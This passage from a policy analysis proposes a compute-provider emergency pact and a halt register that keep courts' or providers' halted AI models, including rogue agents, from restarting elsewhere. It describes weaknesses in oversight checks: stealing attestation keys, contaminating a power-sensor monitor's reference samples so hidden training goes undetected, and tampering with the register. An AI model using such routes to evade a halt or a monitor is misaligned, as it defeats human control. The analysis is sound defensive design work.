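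Other methods vary in how well they resist tampering. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) finds that extensive further training weakens some older weight fingerprints, while its own method still gives a similarity close to 1 for every retrained version of Llama 2 tested. *SELF* (2025) reports that its fingerprint still pointed to the original model after the weights were deliberately altered to resemble those of an unrelated one. All of these methods, including the lineage score, require access to the model or its weights, which providers normally promise customers not to inspect.

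### Chips that prove what they are running

Some chips have protected areas that can certify which program they ran, so B may not have to rely on that promise. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls the signed certificate an attestation. B could ask a displaced customer for an attestation that matches the model named on its pass.

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on these protections. According to SecurityWeek, someone with physical access to a server can extract the keys that sign attestations, which also undermines the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its technology is still not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind.

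An attestation is stronger evidence when the party being checked can't reach the hardware. A customer renting machines in B's guarded building can't touch them, so B can place reasonable trust in an attestation about the customer's program. B's own staff can reach the machines, so an attestation from B's hardware would be weak evidence to a court that B wasn't secretly running a halted model. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes researchers who advise against letting arbitrary parties join a network as trusted machines. The pact should likewise accept attestations only from sites that the coordinator has inspected.

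In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) judges that attestation of AI workloads still needs research before regulators could depend on it. Ansari also reports that the protection covers only single chips, but this finding relies on older sources and may be out of date.

A sensor outside the chip would avoid the problem of stolen keys. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. Software learned the current's pattern during permitted work and raised an alarm when the pattern changed. The software detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

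The monitor can miss hidden training if training data contaminates the samples that set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson mixed 18 five-second samples of training into the 340 used to set the threshold, the monitor missed every instance of one kind of hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work. The study used only one chip and a very small model. Such a sensor could catch a displaced customer who had declared inference but was secretly training, but Kimpson didn't test whether it could identify which model was answering users.

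| Check | What B learns | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed passes and orders | Whether A was running these exact files and had not halted them | Signatures are routine, but no shared register exists | A short gap before a pass expires |
| Identity passed on by A | Who the customer is and who owns it | Routine, with varying standards | Shell companies and resellers |
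| Exact file fingerprint | Whether two files are identical | Routine | Any change defeats it |
| Lineage score | Whether two models share an ancestor | Research on small models | Flags harmless relatives |
| Attestation | Which program a chip is running | On sale, but immature for regulation | Physical access to the machine |
| Current sensor | Whether a chip does only the declared kinds of work | Tested on one chip | A corrupted reference recording |
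| Location check | Where a chip is | In use on over 100,000 chips | Doesn't show what the chip runs |

The last row refers to Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use it. For now, a pact would have to rely mainly on signed passes, signed orders and know-your-customer checks, and reserve the newer methods for the largest or most suspicious workloads.

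### When B can't complete a check

An emergency may also cut B off from the register or from A's passes. If B then runs workloads it can't check, it may restart one that was halted, but refusing them all leaves harmless customers without service.

Suppose *p* is the chance that an unchecked workload is under a halt, *H* the harm from restarting it in that case, and *D* the harm from making a harmless customer wait. When *p* is small, B should fail open only if

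*p × H < D*

If one in 10,000 displaced workloads is under a halt, and waiting an hour for a check costs a company with a customer-service chatbot $1,000, B should start the chatbot unchecked only if a wrongly restarted workload would do less than $10 million of harm. A dangerous agent could do much more harm than that. For a hospital service whose absence could lead to deaths, waiting is far more harmful, and the service is less likely to be under a halt if the coordinator has approved it in advance.

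Someone who wants to get a halted agent running again could also attack the register. That agent is certain to be under a halt, whatever the average rate for other workloads. B should therefore fail open only for files that an attacker couldn't have substituted.

| Class | Valid pass, but B can't reach the register | No valid pass |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Start at once, and have staff confirm by phone within an hour | Start only software that the coordinator approved in advance, with one of B's own models in place of the customer's |
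| Ordinary | Start if B's copy of the halt notices is less than an hour old, otherwise wait | Offer B's own public models, but run nothing the customer brings |
| Deferrable | Wait | Wait |

B never runs a workload that it knows is under a halt. Deferrable work always fails closed because a training run loses little by waiting, and a halted run that restarts could use thousands of chips.

### Six tests of the pact

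The easiest test is a fire at one of A's sites while A's control plane keeps running elsewhere. The coordinator certifies the loss, and B lends machines to A. A's own halts and suspensions still apply on those machines, so B hardly needs the register. The pact works well here, although customers whose only copy of their data burned can't restart, as in the Gulf.

In another case, A's machines are healthy and a court orders A to halt a model. The customer's failover software detects that the model has stopped responding and requests capacity at B. The coordinator has not certified an outage, so B owes no capacity under the pact. The case is harder if authorities close a whole site because a rogue AI is running there. The coordinator then certifies the loss for the other customers and excludes the workload named in the order. If nobody yet knows which workload is rogue, B should treat everything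 from that site as lacking a valid pass. Hospitals would then get their approved software and a substitute model, and everyone else would wait or use B's public models.

The pact's most important test is the opening example, in which a halt and an outage coincide. In the test, A's control plane also fails, and A's last list still shows the agent as displaced. But A halted the agent hours earlier, so the agent's pass has expired and B refuses it.

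A gap remains if A fails after halting an agent, while the ten-minute pass is still valid and before A can notify the register. B would then start the agent and have to stop it when the court or A's staff reported the halt by phone. If A halts one workload a day, the chance that a random outage falls in the ten minutes after a halt is about 0.7 percent. The gap would be wider if A's systems had been sending false information before they failed, as NYSE's did in 2015.

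A mistaken suspension like Railway's doesn't trigger the pact, because Google had lost no capacity. It also doesn't require other members to suspend the customer. Once the provider withdraws the suspension in writing, the pact should let the coordinator certify a loss that affects a single customer. B could then help Railway during its long recovery, if Railway had kept copies outside Google.

The pact doesn't stop a customer from running a halted workload on an account it already has at B, unless an order binds B too. The customer can't draw on the reserve, but an agent that fits on two servers hardly needs it. Members could close this gap only by copying one another's bans, including mistaken ones.

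Similar problems arise across borders. In the earlier example of a model halted in France, B's promise not to give halted work emergency help also applies in Singapore, so failover software can't restart the model there by accident. The customer can still sign an ordinary contract with B in Singapore if the French order doesn't bind B. If Singapore's law required B to serve the customer, that law would override the pact.

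Some governments can influence data centres outside a court's jurisdiction. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says its new rule is meant to stop companies from evading restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The bureau can do this because those data centres need American chips. Few other countries have this leverage, and many would object to an American order that used it.

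### Would the pact break competition law?

Rivals that agree on whom to refuse risk breaking competition law. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against a guild of clothing designers whose members would not supply shops that sold copied designs. The guild registered designs, heard complaints and punished offenders, and a halt register with an appeals panel looks uncomfortably similar to that system.

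The timing is also poor. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a suit accusing four AI companies of illegally coordinating to slow AI development. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to permit a coordinated slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

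The best reply is that the pact only decides who may draw on a shared emergency reserve. It doesn't require any member to refuse a customer, and every member can still compete for the halted customer's ordinary business. It also doesn't regulate prices or the pace of AI development.

European law offers a fairly close precedent. Spanish lenders shared a register of customers' credit histories, and a consumer association challenged it. *Information Exchanges and the Consumer Interest* (2007) explains that such a register can increase competition because each lender can base its offers on a better understanding of the borrower's risk. In *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 23 November 2006*, the European Court of Justice accepted such registers in principle, provided that the market was not highly concentrated, the register did not reveal which lender supplied the information, and all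 lenders had access on equal terms.

A halt register could meet two of these conditions by hiding which provider a customer came from until that provider had an outage, and by admitting any provider that met its standards. But the cloud market is highly concentrated. Pendleton and colleagues put the three largest providers' share at about two-thirds in 2023.

American lawyers disagree about how much room antitrust law leaves for companies to cooperate on safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) hosts a debate on whether existing principles can recognise genuine safety cooperation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an exemption suggests. The Justice Department also lets companies ask in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Mills (2026), in *AI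 Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, mentions a July bill by Senators Banks and Schiff that would create a narrow exemption for AI labs that share information about threats, but a pact among compute providers might not qualify.

The objection is weakest against entries based on public orders, which members would often have to obey anyway. It remains serious for entries based on dangers that a provider has documented itself, because the provider could use such an entry against a rival's partner. Members could start with entries based on public orders and add the others only after regulators approved them.

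### Confidentiality, attacks and cost

To get help, A has to share customer information with a competitor. B's operations staff receive it only during a certified outage and keep it from their sales colleagues. A missing pass doesn't reveal why A stopped renewing it. The three largest providers have some experience with such precautions. In Pendleton and colleagues' project, according to the Carnegie Endowment, legal advisers made sure all activities complied with antitrust law and gave guidance on confidentiality.

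Two leaks are harder to prevent. B needs its own copy of the halt notices in case the register fails, and even if the coordinator scrambles the names, B could test the names of known companies against its copy. An entry could also reveal a secret order. The Fable 5 letter, for example, was private until Anthropic disclosed it. The entry could omit the ground for such an order, but the customer would then have little to appeal against.

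Attackers could add a false entry to the register to hurt a company, delete a real one to let a halted model run, or take the register down so that nobody could check it. The coordinator could keep five copies on different clouds and accept a change only when three of them agreed. An attacker would then have to corrupt three copies, or stop three from responding, to succeed. A false entry would do limited damage because it would affect only displaced workloads and claims on the reserve. The register would still be vulnerable to someone who stole an issuer's signing key, or to an official who misused one.

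The classes help most with cost. In the earlier calculation, five providers that shared a reserve would each keep 25,000 chips idle, at about $210 million a month. In the example with 100 units, the classes reduced A's request from 70 units to 10. If the same ratio held for the five providers, each would need about 3,600 chips, or $30 million a month. They could avoid even that cost by pausing deferrable jobs instead of keeping chips idle.

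Developers of large models would then bear much of the burden, and many would pay for the ordinary class rather than let a competitor's training run get ahead. If half of A's 60 deferrable units moved to that class, A would need 70 units for its essential and ordinary customers and would have to ask for 40. The pact would work only if the discount for deferrable work were large enough to keep most training runs deferrable.
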